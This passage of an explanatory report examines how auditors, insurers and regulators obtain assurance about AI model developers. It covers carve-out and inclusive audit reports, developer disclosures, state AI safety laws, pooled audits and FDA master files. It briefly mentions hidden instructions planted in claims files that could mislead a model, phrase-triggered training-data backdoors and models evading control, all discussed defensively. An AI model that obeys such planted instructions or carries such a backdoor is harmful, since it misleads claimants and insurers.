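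The insurer may not be able to read the developer's report itself, because access to these reports is restricted and the insurer, which is not the developer's customer, may have no right to see it. The PCAOB's guidance suggests that a user auditor who needs information about a supplier can also send questions through the companies in between, ask for a service auditor to do specific work, or visit the supplier. The developer is unlikely to welcome visits from its customers' customers, so the insurer will often have to trust the application company to read the developer's report on its behalf. The monitoring controls in the application company's report are therefore especially important, because they may be the insurer's only evidence that anyone has read the developer's report.

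### How readers behave

DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) provides some evidence on whether people read such documents. In it, the inspector general of the US Department of Defense examined how the armed forces used commercial cloud services. The federal government assesses each service centrally, through a programme called FedRAMP, and makes the results available to all its agencies. Outside assessors review each service every year, and further reports, some of them monthly, track its known weaknesses and the plans for fixing them. An official in each agency then decides whether a particular system may run on the service. The official need not repeat the assessment but must read the documents and consider what the remaining risks mean for that system. Someone reading a report that carves out a supplier is in much the same position.

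The inspector general's staff selected five military systems, which ran on three cloud services. All three services had the proper authorizations. None of the five officials had reviewed all the required documents or could show that they had.

The Army's official did not know about the requirement and thought the review unnecessary because others had already considered the risks. The officials for the Navy's system and one of the Air Force's relied on scans of their own systems, which could not detect weaknesses in the cloud service. The Marine Corps official never asked for the documents. The official for the other Air Force system said they had read the authorization documents at the start but had no evidence of it, and had not looked at the later monitoring reports.

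The documents listed significant unfixed weaknesses that the officials needed to know about, though the number is redacted in the public version of the audit. DoD OIG found weaknesses that could let attackers bypass the login, raise their own privileges or change the system's settings. An official who had known this could have added protections or demanded them from the provider.

The auditors did not choose the five systems at random, so the sample cannot show how common the problem is, although DoD OIG suspected that it extended across the department. All five officials believed that the central authorization had dealt with the risk, so they accepted it in place of the evidence behind it. They had a formal duty to read the documents and a right to obtain them, whereas an insurer's purchasing staff may have neither. The Army and Navy agreed to reconsider their approvals, while the Air Force's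 reply did not address the point. A federal page that tracks DoD OIG's recommendations lists the one to the Air Force as open.

The second piece of evidence is a survey of AI in British finance by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in the industry. It is their fourth on the subject, and the Bank published it as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks and insurers, and that 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The regulators warned against comparing the years closely because the respondents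 and the scope had changed.

24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built. For the systems they bought, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Wraight reports that 54% had trouble applying their usual rules for managing model risk to vendors' models, and 49% had trouble overseeing systems that third parties supplied or materially influenced.

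Firms can reasonably rely on a supplier's assurance if it is good and someone acts on it, since service auditors write their reports to be relied on. The published figures do not separate type 2 reports from certificates or sales brochures, so the 81% could include firms with excellent evidence and firms with almost none. DIGIT also reports that 94% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. The monitoring figure covers AI in general, not only bought systems, but it is discouraging because a carve-out depends on this kind of follow-up.

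The survey also suggests that many stacks of reports would end at the same few companies. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. The Treasury has designated four cloud and computing providers for direct oversight by the financial regulators, but Wraight notes that regulated firms remain responsible for their own checks on suppliers.

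### Advantages and costs of a carve-out

A carve-out keeps audit costs down because one auditor can examine the developer once for all its customers, and the application company's auditor can finish without the developer's cooperation. Each auditor gives an opinion only on controls they were able to test. If the application company switches to another developer, its customers can replace the developer's report and keep the others, after checking that the assumed controls still fit.

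The carve-out method also protects secrets, because the developer does not have to describe its training methods or unsolved problems in a document that circulates among its customers' customers. Even the insurer benefits from some of this secrecy, since a fraudster could use a list of wordings known to mislead the model.

How much a carve-out weakens the report depends on what it excludes. If the payroll processor carves out its data centre, the report still covers the rules for calculating wages, but if the application company carves out the developer, the report omits the controls over much of what determines a recommendation. A reader could finish a careful report on the claims assistant without learning whether anyone had checked the original model's training data.

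Part of this loss is recoverable, because the developer's model is still in the product even though the report excludes the developer's controls. Whenever the application company tests the finished assistant, it tests that model too. If the assistant misunderstands one unusual injury description in fifty, a reasonable set of test claims will reveal the problem, whichever company caused it. Such tests are much less likely to catch very rare failures, a flaw planted in the training data that only a particular phrase triggers, or an unannounced change the developer makes after the tests. The insurer depends mainly on the developer's own controls for protection against these.

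Linford & Co thinks auditors may have to work around the model. It notes that American accounting reforms after Enron's collapse required auditors to examine the "black box" itself, but considers an AI model's reasoning too complex for that. This complexity is a fair reason not to expect an opinion on how a model reaches its answers, but a much weaker reason to leave the developer's controls untested. An auditor does not have to understand a model's reasoning to find out who approved its release, who could alter its training data or whether customers were notified of a change.

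ISAE 3402 requires a report's scope to be wide enough to be useful, which sets a vague limit on carve-outs. The application company's auditor could cite this requirement in refusing to issue a report whose main safety objectives depend on developer controls for which no evidence exists. But the standard does not specify how much a company may carve out before the scope becomes too narrow, and an auditor who refuses may lose the client to one who does not. The insurer can apply a stricter rule by treating each assumed control as absent until someone produces evidence that it worked. In the example stack, it would accept the access control if the developer's security report covered the stored models, question the developer about the missing notices, and count the test for hidden instructions as not done.

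## What model developers disclose and who checks it

An application company that carves out its model developer has to find evidence about the developer elsewhere. Developers usually offer security reports, certificates, model documentation and test results. For each, the application company needs to know who prepared it, who tested it, which version of the model it covers and whether a company building on the model may rely on it.

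### Security reports and certificates

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer business customers SOC 2 type 2 reports. OpenAI's report covers its ChatGPT business products and its API, and the subjects examined include security and confidentiality. An independent auditor has tested the controls and customers are among the intended readers, so a company building an application on these models may rely on such a report, but only for the systems and subjects it covers.

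A SOC 2 report covers a service over a period, whichever models ran on it during that time. The application company should check that the report covers the service it uses. Many companies use a developer's model through a cloud provider's platform, and a report on the developer's own service may then not cover the machines that handle the claimants' files.

Some developers also hold certificates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one under ISO/IEC 42001. An outside certifier awards it after checking that the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them regularly and reviews its own performance. Customers receive the certificate without the tests and results that a type 2 report contains, and it doesn't show that a particular control worked for a particular model.

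### System cards and outside evaluations

Developers publish most of their safety evidence in system cards. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, the tests it went through, the risks those tests revealed and the safeguards the developer added. The developer writes the card and runs most of the tests. Because the card describes the model at release, it resembles a type 1 report without an auditor's opinion. However, it improves on many type 2 reports by including measurements of what the model does.

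Those measurements are hard for an outsider to use. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied 13 developers for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that their main models had undergone a wide range of evaluations. But the companies often revealed little about their methods and gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that resisted 99% of hidden instructions in a developer's tests may do much worse on new ones in claims files if it saw many of the test instructions in training.

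Some developers let outside evaluators test a model before release. These evaluators try to find out how the model behaves, whereas a service auditor examines whether the developer followed its procedures. An evaluator could supply the failure rate for hidden instructions, but someone would still have to check the release records to see whether the developer kept to its limit. Wan and colleagues also point to unresolved questions about how independent contracted evaluators are and how standardized their methods are.

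The US government tests models too. EY reports that on 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release. An executive order in June formalized such reviews and called for a framework by 1 August. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, a White House official said the framework was finished on time, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the document. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocates asked the president to release it. Without the framework and the results, an application company may learn that the government examined a model but not what it looked for or found.

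### Documentation for companies that build on a model

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation for companies that intend to build those models into their own AI systems, and to keep it up to date. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, though many open-source models are exempt. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture and number of parameters, the technical means of integrating it, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. Where applicable, the developer must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected that data.

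An application company could learn from this list whether a long claims file will fit into the model's input, but it might not learn how often the model misreads such files, because the annex does not require test results or failure rates. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The application company could cite that requirement when it asks about hidden instructions, though the Act also protects the developer's trade secrets and confidential business information.

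The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds procedures for developers that choose to sign it. Its standard form separates information meant for downstream companies from information meant only for regulators. Signatories agree to answer downstream companies' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. These would help an auditor establish what a downstream company knew about the model at a given time.

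The developer prepares all this documentation, and no independent party has to test it before the application company receives it. A separate chapter of the code, for the most capable models, does call for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The full results go to the EU's AI Office, the regulator for these models, and not to application companies. If the insurer merely buys the finished assistant, it does not count as a provider under EU rules, and Article 53 does not require the developer to give it any documentation.

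### The 2025 transparency index

Wan and colleagues compared developers' disclosures using 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The "upstream" indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. The "model" indicators cover its properties, tests and release, and the "downstream" indicators cover its use, monitoring and effects. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

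The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their upstream inputs, averaging 9.2 points out of 34, compared with 13.8 out of 30 for the model and 17.8 out of 36 for downstream matters.

The downstream score only partly covers what an application company needs. It includes protections against attack for outside developers and documentation for responsible use, which help in judging a claims assistant, but also the number of users and the largest government contracts, which don't. Several other useful items fall under the model heading, including the rules for naming and retiring versions, the log of changes, the tests for risks, and quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save computing. Quantization can alter a model's outputs, so if a developer quantizes the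 model on one cloud platform but not another, two customers may get different behaviour from what appears to be the same version. The average scores don't show which of these items a given developer discloses, so the application company has to look up its own developer in the published reports.

Even a high score would not show that a developer's disclosures are accurate, because developers earn points for disclosing information whether or not an auditor has confirmed it. They can also earn points by stating that they lack certain information, such as the energy their cloud host used, and naming the company that has it. Much like a carve-out, this kind of disclosure identifies the supplier to ask but provides no evidence about that supplier.

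The average score was 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. Part of the fall may reflect a different group of companies and harder questions, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers made several others stricter. But some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used to build its model, but in 2025 it did not. The 2025 scores cover models from the first half of that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the developers have since replaced.

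### A developer's package beside a type 2 report

Suppose the developer behind the claims assistant gives the application company a system card, the documentation that Article 53 requires, and a SOC 2 type 2 report on security and confidentiality. The table compares these documents with a type 2 report on the controls that the application company assumes the developer operates.

| Part of a type 2 report | Nearest item in the package | What is missing |
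|---|---|---|
| Management's description of the system | The system card and the EU documentation | How the developer approves a release and decides when to notify customers |
| Management's written statement | A statement in the SOC 2 report | Any statement about controls over the model's behaviour |
| Objectives or criteria | SOC 2 criteria, and risk limits in the system card | A limit for hidden instructions in business documents |
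| Auditor's opinion | An opinion on security and confidentiality | An opinion on the developer's model tests |
| Tests, results and every deviation | Deviations in the security controls, and scores on model tests | Enough detail to repeat the model tests, and a record of releases that broke the rules |
| Period covered | Several months for security, the release date for the system card | Evidence about changes after release |
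| Controls the customer must operate | Usage policy and technical instructions | A link between each instruction and the objective that depends on it |

The package supports only one of the application company's three assumptions, the one about access to finished models, and only if the auditor tested the systems that store them. The scores in the system card are useful background for the hidden-instruction tests. The package contains no evidence that the developer gives 30 days' notice of changes.

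### State laws and the first compulsory audits

Three US states have passed laws requiring large developers to disclose how they manage the most serious risks. The laws cover frontier models, which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
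|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

California and New York have identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the framework, a large developer explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. In the transparency report for each new model, it summarizes its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer writes both documents itself. The New York bill originally required outside auditors, and California's AI policy working group recommended them, but neither final law requires them, according to MultiState's *New York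 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois added an audit requirement, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents as a move from transparency to verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor must have relevant competence, including access to people with technical expertise in model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive materials on its premises and take no copies.

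The Illinois auditor's report has much in common with a type 2 report. It must describe the audit's methods, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain any material deviations and state whether the developer has substantially complied. ISAE 3402 is stricter on one point, because it does not limit the list of deviations to material ones. The Illinois report is easier to obtain, because the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days. The insurer could read both without asking permission. A developer that fails to commission an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

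For the claims assistant, the main limitation is that the audit focuses on catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An assistant that wrongly refuses thousands of valid claims would almost certainly not meet this definition. Some of the evidence might still be useful to the application company, since the framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) from unauthorized changes.

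The auditor also checks the developer largely against a framework that the developer wrote. Like a service organization choosing its own control objectives, the developer can set modest objectives that are easy to meet. The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means standards for auditing financial accounts, which contain no test of whether a safety measure is adequate.

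None of the three laws is designed to cover the later stages of the supply chain. In New York, companies that only build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Such a company would have no duty under that law to tell the insurer how it had tested the finished assistant.

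### The White House accord

Outside audits may begin sooner under a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the other signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether models behave as intended), and to have an internal team check that the controls work. They also agreed that an independent external auditor or evaluator would then assess the controls, and that an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

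The accord creates no legal duties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcement. In December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the agreement sets no date for finishing the audits.

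These dates are in an odd order by accounting standards, because an auditor needs suitable criteria before accepting the work. A firm hired on 31 December might have to accept the work a month before the developer had settled the standards for its controls. The developer could settle them early, or the auditor could help identify gaps before starting the formal examination. But an auditor who then designed the missing controls would later have to assess their own work.

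Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, sees a larger loophole. She argues in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to examine only a few of them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent reviews of the assessors' work.

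Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Fortune discloses, so it stands to gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Her main point is still sound. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both an accounting firm that tests a year of release records and a laboratory that spends two weeks trying to make a model misbehave. Both kinds of work are useful, but a customer could not treat them as equivalent. The Illinois law's rules on competence, payment and financial interests address part of her complaint. The law doesn't expressly exclude a firm that helped design the controls, although the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest, and professional standards may rule out such an engagement.

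The application company may never see the results. Mascellino describes the external auditor reporting to the board committee but doesn't mention giving customers a copy of the report. A developer could choose to share it, and its large customers could require this in their contracts.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. The Illinois law lets them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers may also keep their sources of training data private because naming them could help copyright owners sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case.

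Other reasons for not disclosing are weaker. Of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues invited to take part in the index, only seven submitted reports. One company declined because it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another because its team was too busy. A third considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers. Their scores make it hard to argue that selling to businesses is incompatible with detailed disclosure, though disclosure may still be burdensome.

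Most good reasons for withholding a detail apply to publishing it, not to showing it to an auditor. For example, an auditor could visit the developer's office to inspect a list of wordings that mislead the model, then report only whether the developer had fixed the weaknesses by its own deadline. The Illinois law works roughly this way, and it requires the developer to describe and justify what it removed from the published report, as far as secrecy allows.

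Even with access, an outside assessment is useful only if it is well designed. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The group's example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

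*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a companion article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, adds that assessors struggle to build tests that measure what they intend, and that it is hard to predict how people will use a model in different settings. An assessor at the developer's office is unlikely to have seen the insurer's claims files, or to know that some claimants describe a back injury without using the word "back". The application company could send the developer invented files with hidden instructions and unusual descriptions, and ask for the outside assessor to run them on the model version that the assistant uses. A developer with thousands of customers would probably refuse most such requests, but it might accept one test set from the insurance industry as a whole.

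## The inclusive method: one report that covers the supplier too

If the application company's auditor could also examine the developer, the company would not have to piece together evidence about the developer. Under the inclusive method, the report describes the supplier's relevant controls as well as the service organization's, and the auditor gives an opinion on both.

### What changes in the report

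When the payroll processor carves out its data centre, the data centre's door locks appear in the report only as an assumption. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests them. Under PCAOB guidance, the description must make clear which company operates each control, and the objectives must include everything a customer's auditor would expect the two companies to achieve. The processor therefore has to prepare the description with the data centre.

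Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition of ISAE 3402, the data centre also takes on a service organization's usual duties, including providing its own written statement. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* places this statement directly after the service organization's. The supplier's managers also sign a letter of representations to the auditor. According to Linford & Co, the method requires changes to every section of the report.

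For an AI product, the letter could be as useful as the tests. In it, a company confirms that it has given the auditor all the relevant information and access it agreed to give. It also confirms that it has disclosed any known design deficiencies, and any instances where a control did not work as described. If the company will not confirm that it gave access, the auditor must disclaim an opinion. A developer that knew it had changed a model twice without notice would have to disclose both changes, even if neither was in the auditor's sample. Under a carve-out, the application company's auditor gets no such letter from the developer.

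The PCAOB provides specimen reports for both methods, using the same bank trust department and the same kind of supplier. In the carve-out version, the description covers "only those control objectives and related controls of Example Trust Company". In the inclusive version, the auditor examines "the controls of Example Trust Company and Computer Processing Service Organization", and the opinion applies to both companies. The auditor still does not evaluate the customers' controls. The report is for the trust company's management, its customers and their auditors. The supplier is not on that list, although the report discloses its controls to companies with which it may have no contract.

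For an inclusive report, the PCAOB also allows the auditor to test the service organization's controls over the supplier's work, so a visit to the supplier is not always necessary. Those tests might be enough for a processor that reconciles every file its data centre returns. But an application company sees little of the developer beyond the model's outputs, so its auditor would have to go to the developer to find out who can alter a finished model.

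### Why companies rarely choose it

*Basis for Conclusions* (2009), written by staff of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which issued ISAE 3402, says the inclusive method is "hardly, if ever, used" unless the same auditor also works for the supplier. This is because the auditor is fully responsible for the opinion on everything the report contains about the supplier, and so ordinarily needs full access to the supplier. ISAE 3402 describes the method as generally feasible only if the two companies are related or their contract provides for it.

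The supplier usually has little reason to cooperate. As the PCAOB points out, it is generally not the auditor's client, so the auditor has to consider whether the necessary evidence and letter will be available. The supplier loses nothing directly by obstructing the auditor, whereas a service organization that does so may lose the opinion it is paying for. If the supplier cooperates, most of the benefit goes to another company.

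Linford & Co describes a financial technology start-up that wanted an inclusive report covering its cloud provider. The provider did not allow outside testing, and its own SOC report was too general to rely on. The start-up had to switch to a carve-out partway through and strengthen its own monitoring. Another company assumed its payroll supplier would support an inclusive report, then discovered that the supplier had little documentation, which led to extra tests and delays. Linford & Co believes most smaller companies lack the leverage to demand evidence from suppliers and so have to carve them out.

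Schellman also finds that companies rarely choose the inclusive method, and that those that do usually have a smaller supplier with no SOC report of its own. An AI application company may well have such a supplier. It might, for example, pay a ten-person firm to label past claims as rightly or wrongly decided, then fine-tune the model on the labels. Careless labelling could teach the assistant to refuse valid claims, and a firm that small would probably let an auditor in to keep the contract. The method is therefore most practical for the suppliers with the least bargaining power, and the developer is unlikely to be one of them.

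Under ISAE 3402, a company that cannot arrange access to a supplier may have a reasonable justification for switching to a carve-out. This can be hard to distinguish from narrowing the scope to avoid an unfavourable opinion. A developer that expected an auditor to find unannounced model changes could refuse access, which would give the application company an acceptable reason to leave the developer out. The report must state which method the company used, but the standard does not require it to mention an abandoned attempt at the other, so an insurer would have to ask whether the developer refused access.

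### Large developers and small customers

The inclusive method suits a business that trains a foundation model, adapts it to claims work and sells the finished assistant itself. If the model team works in a separate subsidiary, the parent can instruct both companies to admit the same auditor. The model team is not a supplier if one company does all this, and its controls then belong in the company's own description.

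That auditor could sample model changes from the research team's release log and trace each one through the product team's tests to the notice the insurer received. If the researchers had found a wording that misled the model, the auditor could check when the product team learned of it and when customers received a fix. The company could still weaken the report by choosing objectives that hardly concern the model, and it would probably carve out any cloud host it did not own.

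A small application company cannot give the model's developer instructions. It probably bought access to the model on standard terms, and the developer would barely notice if it left. Even a cooperative developer could not easily agree to every request. If 1,000 application companies each commissioned an inclusive report every year, the developer would face 1,000 examinations of largely the same controls, or about four every working day. If each took ten days of staff time, the developer would need about 45 full-time employees to deal with auditors. Its managers would also have to sign 1,000 statements and 1,000 letters. A single shared report would require one examination and ten days of staff time.

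The application companies' own controls need examining either way, so the inclusive method would take 2,000 examinations in total and a shared report would take 1,001. The inclusive method would take fewer if application companies used the same auditors, since a firm with 100 of them as clients might be able to test the developer's controls once and use the evidence in all 100 reports.

Some of the duplicated work would have value, because if only one auditor examines the developer and overlooks a weakness, all 1,000 customers rely on the same mistake. But paying for 999 more examinations is an expensive way to reduce that risk, especially if the other auditors follow the same standard, interview the same staff and overlook the same things. A more serious limitation for the insurer is that a shared report is written for common needs, so it might include tests for hidden instructions in emails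 but not in repair estimates.

### Pooled audits of cloud providers

European financial institutions had a similar problem with cloud providers, because they needed an unrestricted right to audit a provider before they could move regulated work to its cloud. A speaker from Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, recalls in HashiCorp's *Agile with Compliance* that the first request for a full audit was incompatible with the American provider's culture. Deutsche Börse was also too small to audit such a large company alone, so it formed the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group with other institutions. The group later grew to more than 40 members.

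The group began in June 2017 and tried the method on Amazon Web Services (AWS) later that year. *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)* (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018) describes the arrangements for the next audit, of Microsoft. Each institution must already be a customer of the provider and have an audit right in its contract. The provider waives its confidentiality agreements so that the participants can discuss what they find. The participants' internal auditors do the work, rather than an outside firm hired by the group. All participants share the evidence and the report, but each forms its own opinion.

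Girg and Bahnemann illustrate the reduction in effort with two institutions that use the same provider. If each institution conducts a separate audit that takes 100 units of the provider's effort, the total is 200. If 80 of those 100 units concern matters that both institutions need to examine, they can examine them together once, and the total falls to 80 + 20 + 20 = 120. Under the same assumptions, audits for *n* customers take 80 + 20*n* units instead of 100*n*.

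| Customers | Provider's effort, separate audits | Provider's effort, pooled audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 120 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 880 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 20,080 |

When a provider has many customers, pooling saves it almost 80% of the effort, and nearly all the remaining work is answering individual customers' questions. A developer with 1,000 customers might therefore agree to a pooled audit of its common controls but refuse to do 20 units of work on each customer's special concerns.

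Pooled audits have become routine for some cloud providers. AWS completed its fifth annual round in 2023. The 2024 round ran from February to December, with all fieldwork done on site at one location in Europe and one in North America. According to AWS, the auditors examined subjects including access controls, incident response, change management and the oversight of suppliers. AWS published a quotation from the group's coordinators praising its cooperation, but no findings. *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021) reports that Google Cloud completed its 2020 round entirely remotely. In London, the accounting firm Grant Thornton took part in a separate pooled audit on behalf of British and international banks, which WCIT (2025), an association of information technologists, announced in January 2025.

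The institutions gained access partly because regulation required them to have it and the providers wanted their business. Application companies have no comparable regulatory right against a model developer. Even large banks lack access to cloud providers' resilience and security test results, according to The Stack, which lists this among the issues surrounding Common Cloud Controls, a joint project whose members include Citi and Goldman Sachs.

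Girg and Bahnemann also separate security *of* the cloud, which the group examines, from security *in* the cloud, which includes how each customer manages its users and protects its data. A pooled audit of a developer would probably have a similar boundary. It could cover the release log and access to finished models, but not the fine-tuned assistant. Under the cloud group's terms, an insurer that bought only the finished assistant could not take part because it would have no contract with the developer.

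All of these audits were of cloud providers. AWS does not name the services that the 2024 auditors selected, so those services may have included some that host foundation models. But an audit of hosting would not cover how a developer trains a model or decides to release it.

### Master files for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review a supplier's secrets without revealing them to the supplier's customer. A company that sterilizes medical devices, for example, may be willing to describe its process to the FDA but not to the device maker. FDA's *Device Master Files* explains that the supplier can submit the information directly to the FDA and give the device maker a letter of authorization to include in its application. The FDA then consults the file when it reviews the device. One file can support many applications, so the supplier does not have to negotiate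 access with every customer's auditor.

The FDA may inspect the supplier's facilities as part of the review. The supplier should notify the device maker before changing its product or process. It cannot withdraw its authorization once the FDA has used the file and approved the application. An incomplete or inaccurate file may harm the device maker's application, even if the device maker has never seen the file.

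The FDA is considering the same arrangement for foundation models. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026 proposes voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master Files", according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) had already suggested master files for AI models in drug development, because a developer might be unable or unwilling to give a drug company enough access. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a foundation model can affect when a device refuses a request and which version is in use, while the device maker may know little about the model.

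Filing would not mean the FDA had approved the model for any medical use. Device makers would still have to show independently that their products are safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports. A file's value would also depend on what the developer put in it. The FDA has no specific content requirements for existing master files, and one possibility in the discussion paper is for developers to submit model cards, which summarize a model's properties and tests. If they submitted only the cards they already publish, the FDA would learn little that a device maker could not find for itself.

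The scheme is still an idea. The paper is not draft guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The comment period closed on 19 October, and *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, counts more than 500 responses with competing advice.

An insurance regulator could set up a similar system for claims assistants, but it would need staff who could judge a developer's evidence. It would also need a reason to read the developer's file. The FDA consults a master file because a device maker has applied to sell a product. If insurers could use claims assistants without applying to anyone, the regulator might never read the file.

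### An evaluator both sides accept

The developer and its customers could instead agree on an outside evaluator. The developer would give the evaluator confidential access to its models and release records, and the customers would help choose the tests. Insurers and application companies could contribute a shared set of invented claims files. The evaluator would report how many of the hidden instructions worked on each model version and whether the developer followed its own limit when it released that version. The evaluator would show the successful wordings only to the developer.

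Who pays the evaluator would affect how far customers could trust the result. If the developer paid the whole fee, it could replace an evaluator whose findings it disliked. If 1,000 application companies each contributed $500 a year, they would have $500,000 a year for tests, and the developer could not end the work by withdrawing its money. It could still withdraw the evaluator's access, so the customers would need a contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period.

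Parts of this arrangement already exist for foundation models. Some developers let outside evaluators test their models before release, and Illinois will require independent audits of the largest developers. But a developer or a government arranges these reviews, and the application companies do not choose the tests.

The developer's own service auditor could also take on the role. This is the exception the IAASB staff allowed for, because an auditor who already works for the supplier has the access an inclusive report requires. With the developer's consent, the firm could issue inclusive reports for application companies at a modest extra cost. Its independence would need close attention, since the developer might pay it more than all the application companies together.

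| Arrangement | Who gets access to the developer | Who sees the results | What may remain untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive report | The application company's auditor | The application company, the insurer and their auditors | The insurer's own controls |
| Pooled audit | The participating customers' auditors | The participants and the developer | The fine-tuned assistant |
| Master file | The regulator | The regulator, which may reveal only its decision on the product | Whether controls worked between inspections |
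| Jointly chosen evaluator | The evaluator | The customers in summary, the developer in full | Attacks and uses outside the agreed tests |

The best choice for the claims assistant depends on the control. Notice of model changes and access to finished models matter to all the developer's customers in much the same way, so a pooled audit or a shared report could cover both. A jointly chosen evaluator could use realistic claims files to test for hidden instructions. If the developer also allowed the evaluator to test the fine-tuned version, the insurer would get evidence about the model it uses.

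## Controls the customer must operate

Even an inclusive report on the claims assistant would leave out the insurer's own controls. If the insurer's claims handlers approve every recommended refusal without opening the file, careful work by the developer and the application company won't help a claimant whose valid claim the assistant misread. Service organizations therefore list the controls they expect their customers to operate.

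### An opinion with a condition

The payroll processor can calculate wages correctly only from correct hours, so it may assume that a manager at the manufacturer approves the hours before sending them. Accountants call this approval a complementary user entity control, or customer control for short. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition of ISAE 3402 defines it as a control that the service organization, when designing its service, assumes its customers will operate. The organization must identify the control in its system description if a control objective depends on it.

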